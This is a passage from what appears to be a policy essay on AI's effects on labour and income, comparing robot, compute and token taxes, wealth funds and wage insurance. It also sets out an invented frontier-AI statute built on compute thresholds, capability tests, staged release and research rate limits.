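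Countries can differ in their AI models, their compute or their use of AI. China trails the United States in models and compute, but a gap in use can arise even where the same models are on sale. Mouabbi and Stumpner's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms* (2026) uses a European Central Bank survey of 4,968 firms in 12 euro-area countries, 625 of them French. French firms reported significantly less AI use than the others, and differences in size and industry didn't explain the gap. They were less likely to cite a lack of skills and more likely to cite data, privacy and ethical concerns. Some of the gap may therefore reflect firms' choices, which a government should treat differently from a lack of access.

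### Why power may matter more than income

A government can tax profits and pay the money to workers, so it can correct an unequal distribution of income as long as the public can make it act. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects politics to limit how far the labour share can fall, for roughly this reason. But this assumes that ordinary people keep their political influence, which comes partly from rulers and employers needing them. Workers can strike, officials can resign and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. A country with a labour share of 45% and ten competing AI developers might then be safer than one with a labour share of 55% and a single developer, because the public in the first country could still make the government change taxes.

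Lost wages hurt people now, while an extreme concentration of power through AI is still a prediction. Income and power are also hard to separate. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, thinks labour's share of income has fallen mainly because workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. Even so, income figures would be a poor warning of concentrated power, since a government that no longer answered to anyone could keep paying generous benefits.

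The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for compute is a reasonable first measure of power over AI. A second is the gap in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model available to the public, which embedded evaluators could measure in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Officials could also record how long each essential public service would take to switch to another supplier's model. The number of people who have to agree before a company or government can change what its most capable systems are allowed to do may be the most important measure, but it is also the hardest to obtain. An auditor could determine it for one organisation by examining its procedures and access controls, but no statistical agency could collect it by survey.

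### Using these figures in a rule

Most of the economic figures appear within weeks or months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), for example, does not include gross domestic income until its second estimate for each quarter.

| Figure | Publisher | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Quarterly | About 8 weeks |
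| US labour share in nonfarm business | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quarterly | About 5 weeks, then revised at about 10 |
| US employment by age and AI exposure | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Monthly | About 6 weeks for the August 2026 study |
| French hiring by age and AI exposure | Banque de France and HEC Paris | No fixed schedule | About 6 months |
| Canadian hiring by age and AI exposure | Statistics Canada | Monthly survey, occasional studies | About 3 months |
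| AI use by euro-area firms | European Central Bank | Occasional questions in a regular survey | About 5 months |
| Concentration of compute, access to models | Companies and research groups | Irregularly | Varies |

Interpreting the figures takes much longer than publishing them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap among young workers in August 2025, after developers had replaced their best models several times. The figures are therefore poor early warnings, because anyone who waits for a clear effect on employment will be responding to models that are years old.

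Data revisions make an exact labour share threshold an unreliable trigger for payments to workers. In September 2026, Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) reported that the labour share had hit a record low of 52.8%. Two months later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave 53.0% as the lowest figure in the series, so it must have revised the earlier figure upwards. A law that started payments when the share fell below 53% would have started them because of a figure that was later revised. An individual job loss, as in unemployment benefit, is a more practical trigger.

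The employment and income figures hardly work as limits. No single company controls the labour share, so a regulator couldn't say who had broken the rule. A limit on dismissals would apply to identifiable firms, but it would miss most of the change in the United States and France, where firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. A limit on concentration is more promising, because a regulator could review any company whose share of frontier compute passed, say, 40%, and could know that share long before its effects reached workers or voters. The rule would have to count subsidiaries together, as would a threshold based on research spending.

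The economic figures work best as outcome measures, because they directly measure things many people care about and no developer can improve them by adjusting a test. Their main weakness is that they don't show whether AI caused a change, and better data would help. ADP's records don't identify firms, so researchers can't match them to data on which firms use AI. The French survey can be matched this way, but only for one date. If statistical agencies asked the same firms about their AI use every few months and linked the answers to payroll records, they could see whether hiring fell before or after a firm adopted AI. They should also publish the exposure index, age groups and comparison period in advance, since the Canadian and American results show how much those choices could affect the answer.

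## Taxes, transfers and other rules aimed at distribution

If a government finds that AI is lowering some people's incomes, it can change how companies develop and use AI, for example by taxing automation so that firms keep more workers. Or it can let AI develop freely and use taxes and benefits to compensate the people who lose income. Most economists start out favouring compensation, because of a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971.

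### Why economists hesitate to tax machines

Suppose a publisher can produce an issue of a magazine with $100 of AI services or $105 of writers' time. A 10% tax on AI services raises their price to $110, so the publisher hires the writers. The tax brings in no money, and the issue uses $5 more in resources than necessary. If the government taxed magazine sales instead, the publisher would still use AI, and the government would have money to give the writers.

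Diamond and Mirrlees proved more generally that even a government that has to rely on taxes that distort people's choices should not tax the inputs firms use to make other things. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this result to AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. As long as people remain the main consumers, they would tax the AI services people buy for themselves, but mostly not the chips, robots and AI services businesses use in production.

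The proof requires a government to have enough separate taxes to affect every relative price, including the pay of each kind of worker, and real governments don't have that many. An accountant and a machinist who both earn $50,000 pay the same income tax, so an income tax cut can't compensate only the machinist when robots take over machining. A tax on robots can help by raising machinists' wages relative to accountants'. The magazine example also assumes that the writers could do equally valuable work elsewhere. If they would otherwise spend a year unemployed, hiring them costs society much less than $105.

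### Three estimates of the right tax

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy with routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only what people earn. If it is too generous to low earners, the higher-paid non-routine workers can cut their hours, earn as little as a routine worker and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government be more generous.

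The best robot tax in their model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before the policy began have retired, and helping later routine workers would discourage young people from learning other skills. But a government would be tempted to break this plan, since it could always help the current routine workers by taxing robots again.

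Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate the best tax on robots mainly from robots' measured effect on wages at different income levels, without assuming exactly how robots and workers combine. An April 2022 draft put the tax at 3.78% to 6.42%, but Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives the later estimate of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The best tax might fall as robots spread, even if inequality keeps rising, because each additional robot would affect wages less.

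Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that taxing automation can be justified even if the government doesn't care about equality. Displaced workers take time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on while they look. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The best tax in the model starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22.

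The tax raises overall welfare by the equivalent of only 0.20% of consumption, whereas a draft by Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had put the gain at 4%. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Wage supplements of about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation would help this group as much as the tax does, though Beraja and Zorzi think governments would struggle to afford the total cost.

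| Model | Reason for a tax | Best tax | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Income tax can't single out routine workers | 5.1%, then 2.2% and 0.6% | Zero after three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Income tax can't single out the workers robots affect | 1–3.7% | May fall as robots spread |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow enough | 5–7% in the first decade | Roughly zero by year 25 |

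All three models support a small tax, and in two of them it is explicitly temporary. It is less clear that the results apply to AI. If better algorithms cut the cost of running an AI model of a given ability to a third each year, the falling price would offset a 7% tax in about three weeks. The model with routine workers also assumes that machines widen the wage gap. If AI mainly replaces well-paid programmers and lawyers, it could narrow the gap, which would remove that reason for taxing AI.

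### Steering AI towards work that needs people

A tax can also influence which technologies companies invent. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that a company choosing between a better robot and a better tool for nurses ignores how its choice affects everyone else's wages. When redistribution is costly, they would tax technologies that replace workers and encourage those that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood explain that this approach stops working once labour has lost most of its value, although a government could still steer innovation towards lowering the prices of things people buy.

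The main objection is that regulators can't tell the two kinds of technology apart in advance. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) notes that in customer support, AI helped novices most. An employer could use such a tool to train more novices or to do without expensive experienced staff. To classify a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to predict how customers will use it. Usage records would help, but they exist only once the model is on sale.

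A government can remove tax advantages for automation without having to decide whether software replaces people or helps them. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100, of which $25 is tax, and software that does the same job costs $95, of which $5 is tax. The firm saves $5 by buying the software, even though before tax the software costs $90 and the worker costs $75. Taxing both at the same rate would make the worker the cheaper choice.

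*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, concludes that modest tax reforms could raise American employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. If the government can't adopt the best overall tax system, the paper also supports an extra tax on automation, because automating tasks that are barely worth automating displaces workers without raising productivity much. This tax would again require a definition of automation.

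The Tax Foundation disputes that automation reduces demand for labour at all. It cites data from 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, in which robots raised wages and productivity without reducing total hours worked, though with some evidence of harm to low-skilled workers. But in the American data from 1990 to 2007 that Costinot and Werning used, more robots were associated with lower employment and wages. Neither study covers AI that can write or program.

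### Taxing compute, tokens and profits

If workers' share of income keeps falling, governments will need other things to tax. Korinek and Lockwood derive a ceiling on what labour taxes can raise, which can be written as

maximum labour-tax revenue as a share of GDP = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* is how strongly the taxable work people do responds to taxes. With *ε* at 0.5, the ceiling is 40% of GDP when workers receive half of all income, but only 18% when they receive a fifth.

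Much of the 2026 debate concerns a compute tax, which can mean a tax on owning chips and data centres or a tax on using them. The Cato Institute (2026) lists the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson as supporters of the tax. A tax on owning chips discourages companies from building data centres, or encourages them to build abroad. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares the tax's economic damage to that of tariffs. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that both sides of the debate rely on overconfident predictions about how AI will affect work.

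Korinek and Lockwood would reserve taxes on AI equipment mainly for a more distant future in which AI systems produce most output and consume much of it for their own purposes. People could then share in the output only by taxing the systems' capital. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4%.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax on AI use, which would add a percentage to the bill for the tokens a model processes. The AI company would pay the tax but could pass it on to customers. The country where people use the model would collect the money, which would help countries that have no large AI companies. Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use.

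Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services a year in one country, $70 billion to businesses and $30 billion to individuals. A 10% token tax exempts sales to businesses. If companies raise prices for individuals by 10% and individuals use 10% less, the tax brings in 10% of $27 billion, or $2.7 billion a year. The fall in American workers' share of income since 1970 is worth $2.8 trillion a year, about a thousand times as much. Taxing sales to businesses too might raise nearly four times as much revenue, which would still be small by comparison.

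The tax would also do nothing for a junior writer, because the publisher, as a business, is exempt. Without the exemption, a publisher that replaced a $50,000 writer with $2,000 of tokens would pay an extra $200. Only a tax above 2,400% would make the writer cheaper. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. Exempting businesses largely defeats that aim, so the token tax makes more sense as a way to raise money.

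Companies could reduce the tax in several ways. If it were a fixed amount per token, a developer could pay less by making its tokens longer. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids that problem but collects nothing from a free chatbot that earns its money from advertising, or from people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A company can also misreport its token counts. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the counts, though a developer that owns its data centres would be checking its own. If the check failed, the tax would be estimated from average use, with inspection of the model's workings as a last resort.

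Taxing exceptional profits could raise more. Suppose a company invests $100 billion and needs to earn $8 billion a year to make the investment worthwhile, but earns $30 billion. A 50% tax on the extra $22 billion raises $11 billion and leaves the company with $19 billion, so it would still have invested. A 50% tax on all profit would raise $15 billion from this company, but an ordinary company that expected to earn $8 billion would keep only $4 billion, so it wouldn't invest.

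It is hard to tell which profits are exceptional. If only one AI company in four succeeds, investors may have backed all four for the chance of making the winner's $30 billion profit. A fair tax would have to share the losers' losses as well as the winner's profits, which is hard to arrange. AI companies can also move profits by transferring software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* therefore proposes higher rates for the most profitable companies, building on the existing international agreement on minimum corporate tax. Countries competing for AI investment would have to cooperate.

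### Sharing ownership of AI

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to share its profits if they become extraordinary. It might promise 20% of any annual profit above $500 billion, so it would give away $20 billion if it earned $600 billion. Companies may agree to this readily because it costs them nothing unless they become enormously successful. But the promise is voluntary, so a company that never makes one owes nothing. Unless the promise is a binding contract that also covers subsidiaries, a company could drop it or earn the profits through a subsidiary, and it would be most tempted to do so when the most money was at stake.

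A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them dividends, as Alaska's does with oil money. Korinek and Lockwood regard such a fund as insurance because its returns stay modest if AI stalls and rise if AI transforms the economy. But a fund that buys shares at the market price gains only what other investors gain, and the government must first raise the money. Taking the shares without paying would avoid that expense, but investors would fear it could happen again.

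The fund would also have to be enormous to replace wages. A $1 trillion fund paying out 4% a year would give each of about 340 million Americans around $120 a year. Paying 260 million adults $1,000 a month would take $3.1 trillion a year. At the same payout rate, that would require a fund of $78 trillion, more than twice the country's annual income. A fund could supplement wages or other benefits long before it could support people by itself.

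Individual capital accounts also take a long time to build up. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years and $7,000 in 40. Anthropic (2026) wants such accounts for all working-age adults but acknowledges in its Economic Policy Framework that they would not cushion job losses in the near term.

### Wage insurance and automatic benefits

Wage insurance helps sooner. If it covered half of lost pay, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $10,000 a year from the government. Payments are usually capped and last for a limited time. Anthropic's framework cites American evidence that the policy gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Employers might exploit it by offering lower wages and letting the government make up part of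 the difference. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job.

Automatic benefits start when an indicator crosses a level that legislators set beforehand. Since 1970, the United States has had a program that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. The extensions can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states. It also recommends modernising the states' computer systems, because many states took months to pay the extra benefits during the pandemic.

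Anthropic would match policy to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would expand capital accounts and introduce wage insurance and tax credits for companies that retrain workers instead of laying them off. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and pay for basic needs once the benefits ran out. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, it would consider lasting income support and new taxes. That last threshold needs a definition, because American unemployment peaked at nearly 15% in 2020 but at about 25% in the 1930s.

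The unemployment rate is easy to understand and officials publish it every month, but it could miss much of the harm. A writer who takes a lower-paid job in a care home isn't unemployed. The rate may also be slow to reflect a hiring freeze, which Chen expects to be AI's first effect on jobs. The American labour force is about 170 million, so 8.5 million more people would have to be out of work before unemployment rose from 5% to 10%. Anthropic would also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but it doesn't say what values would trigger help.

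OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that tax rates and dividends could respond to indicators such as job displacement or the labour share. A formula that changed payments gradually would handle revised data better than a single threshold. If each percentage-point fall in the labour share added $100 to a yearly dividend, a revision of 0.2 points would change the payment by $20 instead of switching it on or off.

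### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI published its ideas in April and Anthropic published its framework in June.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Higher taxes on top capital gains and sustained AI profits; taxes related to automated labour | Candidates for extreme disruption only: capital gains, consumption, and AI use by tokens, compute or revenue |
| Ownership | A public wealth fund for all citizens | Universal capital accounts, possibly holding shares in AI companies |
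| Automatic support | Cash, training and wage insurance above set levels of disruption | Help that expands with the unemployment rate |
| Employers | Incentives to keep and train workers | Tax credits for keeping and redeploying workers |

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* gives no figures for the levels at which support would expand, and The Decoder points out that the company's paper doesn't explain how to finance the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas exploratory and reports more than 400 responses. Anthropic gives more detail on benefits but says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the most severe scenario, in which the new taxes would apply. An earlier Anthropic list of policy ideas, not all of which the company endorsed, suggested considering automation taxes in a moderate scenario.

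Both companies are therefore vaguest about the measures that would cost them most. Amodei is a little more direct and suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income. Anthropic also supports government rules, applied to every firm, to slow displacement if unemployment approaches 10%.

According to Brookings, the proposals under discussion include more generous unemployment insurance, public wealth funds and taxes on tokens, and sitting officials and candidates in the 2026 elections have championed some of them.

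The two companies' documents are proposals rather than bills, but some related measures are already law. The US federal government has created capital accounts for children at birth, which Anthropic wants to make permanent and extend to adults. South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, and Nevada has put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

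### Whether distributional policy needs to mention AI

A government could design most distributional policies without defining AI. Unemployment benefits already work without such a definition, and wage insurance, sales taxes and taxes on exceptional profits can too. This approach is fairer to workers and much easier to run. If benefits were only for people displaced by AI, officials would have to prove that AI caused each claimant's job loss, which economists can't yet establish even for whole occupations.

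General policies don't serve every aim, however. A government that wants to slow or steer automation has to know which technologies it is taxing, and predicting which workers will need help requires figures on AI use. Benefits don't prevent power from becoming concentrated, and a limit on one company's share of frontier compute has to target compute. But if the aim is to give people money, a general rule will usually work better than one specific to AI.

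### Whether help would come too late

Redistributing afterwards works only if people keep enough influence to make a government do it, and Irwin and colleagues doubt that they will. They cite Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but wages stagnated because workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share. They also compare a future government funded by taxes from AI to governments that are funded by oil and have little need of their citizens' work. They conclude that legislators should pass new taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so.

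The historical comparisons are weaker than they look. Few British workers could vote in 1830. Irwin and colleagues also wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway, another oil producer, has a large public fund and remains a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, so its success is also a reason to set up distribution rules before the money arrives.

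Owners of AI companies might support redistribution out of self-interest, because businesses need customers. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, according to Chen, and many of them do office work that AI could take over. If their pay fell, firms would sell less and might automate faster to cut costs, which would reduce pay again. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, and the spiral becomes explosive only if AI improves and spreads much faster than new kinds of work appear. Even then, the need for customers gives companies less reason to share power than to share income.

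Automatic benefits are a precaution that costs little if the disruption never comes. But a later government could repeal them, and workers who had lost the power to strike or bargain would find it harder to prevent that. Shares that people own would probably be harder to take away, but the accounts holding them need decades to grow. A government worried about lost bargaining power would therefore have to start the accounts long before unemployment figures showed a need for them.

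## Writing one rule that uses several variables

A government that wants to stop dangerous AI releases and also help writers who have lost work needs several instruments, as Tinbergen's rule implies, because neither a capability test nor cash benefits can do both. It has to write each instrument in terms of a suitable variable. An invented statute shows how the variables could fit together.

### An invented statute

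The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development over the past 36 months. A developer must register two weeks before starting a run that it expects to cross the compute threshold. A covered developer must submit every new general-purpose model that scores higher on a combined capability index than any it has submitted before. This applies however little compute the new model took, because otherwise an efficient successor to a large model could escape the rule. Narrow biology models would need a separate clause.

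Ball's draft statute counts research spending that is recognised under standard accounting rules and mostly attributable to frontier research, and it excludes general overhead. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, counts research spending regardless of how a company treats it in its accounts. The invented statute copies the FRONTIER Act's definition because it gives companies less room to shrink the total.

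Capability tests then decide which duties apply. An agency picks independent testers, who have 30 days to examine the model with its safeguards off. In the cyber test, the model attacks a simulated company network 20 times, and a single success counts. A model that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts has a 1% chance (0.8^20) of failing all 20, compared with 33% if it had only five attempts. The testers also calculate how much the developer's best index score has risen in the past 12 months.

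If a model succeeds in the cyber test, its developer has to release it in stages. For 60 days, only 200 vetted organisations may use it while outside experts attack its safeguards. If the experts break the safeguards, the stage lasts another 30 days and they try again. Otherwise, general release follows. Until general release, the developer can't use the model for research on more capable models.

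A rate limit applies if a developer's best model outscores every public model and the developer's best score has risen by more than 20 points in 12 months. The developer must then use no more than 30% of its compute for research on more capable models until its yearly gain drops below 20 points. For comparison, the recent pace at the frontier is 14 points a year. A company that is still catching up to the best public model can improve at any speed.

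Each March, a statistical agency publishes figures on young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI and on access to new models. These are outcome measures, so they impose no duties on developers, but the government has 90 days from publication to announce whether it will change the policy.

Model M's developer has spent $2 billion over three years. If it trained Model M early in 2027, the statute would apply like this:

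| Date | Figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Planned training compute of 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP | The developer registers |
| 1 March 2027 | Compute passes 10^26 FLOP, 29 days into a 42-day run | Training continues, because compute is only a trigger |
| 15 April 2027 | Post-training ends | Testers get the model |
| 15 May 2027 | 3 successful attacks in 20; yearly gain of 12 points | Staged release, but no rate limit |
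| 14 July 2027 | Outside experts defeat the safeguards | 30 more days of restricted access |
| 13 August 2027 | The experts fail against improved safeguards | General release |
| 1 March 2028 | Model N, trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, makes 12 successful attacks in 20 and outscores every public model; yearly gain of 24 points | Staged release, and a cut in the research share from 60% to 30% |
| 31 March 2028 | Small organisations got 6 of the 200 early places; the employment shortfall among young people in exposed jobs rose from 12% to 15% | The agency reserves 50 places for small organisations, and the labour ministry reviews wage insurance |

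Model N is more dangerous than Model M but took half as much compute, so a law that applied the compute threshold to each model separately would not have covered Model N.

The yearly gain is the least reliable number in the table. If each index score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 5, so the true gain could be between 19 and 29. The statute still uses the measured value because the limit is temporary and the agency recalculates the gain every quarter.

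### Where the variables pull against each other

The rate limit slows research but speeds up adoption. Suppose the developer uses 40,000 chips on average, with 24,000 for research on more capable models, 14,000 for customers and 2,000 for safety work. The limit cuts the research chips to 12,000. If 10,000 of the freed chips go to customers, the developer can handle 71% more customer use of its existing models. Customers benefit, but publishers may replace junior writers sooner. A government worried about both the pace of research and job losses would need to expand support for workers when it imposed the limit, without waiting for the employment figures.

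Staged release protects the public from Model M but leaves outsiders further behind. The public waits 120 days after post-training ends, during which the frontier would advance 4.6 index points at its recent pace and 9.2 at twice that pace. The ban on using the model for research stops the developer from exploiting this lead directly, though the developer can still train Model N by other means. The ban could also hold back safety work that overlaps with capability research. Giving some of the 200 early places to outside safety researchers would help with both problems.

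High thresholds spare small firms, but then nobody has to test those firms' models. At Model M's rates, a start-up could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP for about $42 million and stay outside the statute. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends tying coverage to large research investments as a way to protect start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objects to Anthropic's draft bill, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because he expects it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley.

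That seems unlikely if the bill follows Anthropic's published framework, which covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Model M's developer earns $300 million and spends about $670 million, so the framework would exempt it despite the size of its model. The invented statute covers this developer and handles start-ups separately. The agency tests a random sample of uncovered models at public expense, and five tests a year at $5 million each would cost $25 million.

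A compute tax creates a conflict between raising money and slowing development. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer's 24,000 research chips cost $420 million a year. If that budget is fixed, a 10% tax raises $38 million and reduces research compute by 9%. The rate limit cuts the taxable bill to $210 million, so the tax raises only $21 million. A finance ministry that relied on the tax would therefore have a reason to oppose the limit. The invented statute leaves out the tax, and the government can fund support for workers from general taxes.

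### Drafting choices

When a law combines two variables, it matters whether a developer has to meet both conditions or only one. Suppose each condition misses 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly includes 10% of harmless ones, and that these errors are independent. Joining the conditions with "or" misses 4% of the dangerous developers and includes 19% of the harmless ones. Joining them with "and" misses 36% and includes 1%. "Or" is therefore usually better for a trigger, where including a harmless developer leads only to tests and paperwork, and "and" is usually better for a limit. The invented statute follows this pattern. In practice, compute and spending tend to rise together, so the difference between "or" and "and" would be smaller.

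Legislators also have to choose between writing a number into the statute and letting an agency set it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) prefer an agency because it can update a definition faster. They point out that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a developer's own accounting might leave them out too. But a number in the statute gives start-ups more certainty, and elected legislators are accountable for it. American courts have also been limiting how much Congress can delegate to agencies.

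*Congress moves at tech pace*, a generally favourable review of the FRONTIER Act, says officials should be able to lower the bill's compute threshold as well as raise it. The process for changing the threshold is also slow, with a review at least every two years and a delay of at least 180 days before a change takes effect. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a sixteenth in two and a half years. Under the invented statute, the agency can raise or lower the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP with 90 days' notice, and only the legislature can set it outside that range.

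Regulators who have discretion to revise a threshold may not do so. The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds as technology develops (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

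An automatic formula avoids this inertia but can respond badly to unusual cases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, and the invented statute turns this idea into a formula. Each January, the threshold becomes half the training compute of the smallest model that succeeded in a dangerous-capability test the year before. If that were Model N, the threshold for 2029 would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. One tiny distilled model could lower the threshold enough to cover hundreds of harmless ones, so the range has a floor. The agency can also suspend a change for up to a year if it publishes its reasons.

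An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that may be outdated. In the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, the two main sections on frontier developers would have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). So would the ban on state laws about AI development, unless Congress renewed it. It makes sense for those sections and the ban to end together. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's federal duties, its ban on similar state laws could survive alone and leave nothing in their place.

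Expiry is riskier for a limit, because research could surge when it ends. In the invented statute, the rate limit therefore loosens over six months once its three years are up, instead of ending all at once. Registration and testing don't expire, because the government would need their results to decide whether to renew the limit. Orders to suspend a model should expire much sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The government could renew a final order only after a new finding of risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

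Two variables can give conflicting results for the same model. When the EU designates a model below its compute threshold, the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The invented statute borrows this procedure and gives priority to the more specific evidence. If a large model fails every attack in the cyber test, its developer still has to report it but can release it normally. If a start-up's small model succeeds in 4 of 20 attacks during a random test, the agency designates the model and its release is staged, even though its index score is ordinary. The stricter result applies while the developer appeals, and the agency has 60 days to decide.

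All this may not fit into one bill. The Great American AI Act combined safety rules with better labour-market data and disclosure of some AI-related layoffs, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its authors split it into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Legislators who split a bill should use the same definitions in each part and let the agencies share data. Otherwise the labour ministry might count different AI systems from the ones the safety agency tests.

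### Signs that a variable is failing

The agency should decide in advance what evidence would show that a variable has stopped working. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away each bad sign.

| Sign | What to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Models cluster just below the compute threshold | Whether the cluster appeared after the law did | Test a sample of models just below it, and count linked training runs together |
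| Uncovered models cause incidents | What those models have in common | Designate a single model, or add a trigger for the shared feature |
| Every covered model passes | Whether the tests catch a model known to be dangerous | Strengthen the tests if they don't; consider a higher coverage threshold if they do |
| Every covered model fails | Whether freely available older models would fail too | Put more effort into defence, and keep staged release for abilities that are still rare |
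| The research share falls but models improve as fast as before | Whether outside firms are doing the research, or AI is making it more efficient | Count contractors' compute, lower the share, or restrict which models may do research |
| Reviews miss their deadlines | How many models each tester handles | Hire more testers or cover fewer models |

Suppose that in 2028 nine models fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only one falls between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26. The two ranges are proportionally the same width, so the imbalance suggests that developers are avoiding the threshold. They might be training slightly smaller models, which does little harm, or underreporting their compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on figures from the developers, with no independent technical check. Many models far below the threshold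 would be a different problem, which a penalty for avoidance might not fix. Anthropic disclosed that many of its 2026 models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, which points to efficient training more than to avoidance.

A run of passes could mean that the models are safe or that the tests are weak. The agency can find out whether the tests are weak by secretly including a model that its own staff have trained to attack networks. If the testers pass that model, earlier passes are weak evidence of safety, and the agency should retest the models already on sale.

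Missed deadlines may be the earliest sign, and Europe could see them soon. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold a year earlier, so the unit had roughly one person per model, without counting models released since.

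### Building capacity before choosing limits

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock would postpone most of the invented statute's limits. Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, the government would avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on its ability to regulate later. They want more company reporting to governments, legal protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights and much better pay for government experts. Rules should be conditional where possible, so that a duty begins only when a stated event occurs.

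They argue that nobody can predict what transformative AI will be able to do, and that governments have a poor record of regulating technologies in advance. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But they think waiting for clear evidence of danger would also be a mistake, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years. Because the stakes are so high, they would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure. They are much less willing to accept harm to innovation.

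This strategy has support in Congress. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal researchers track how much AI contributes to its own development. The FRONTIER Act is less well equipped to carry out its duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it includes no money for the new office and no power to demand documents after an incident.

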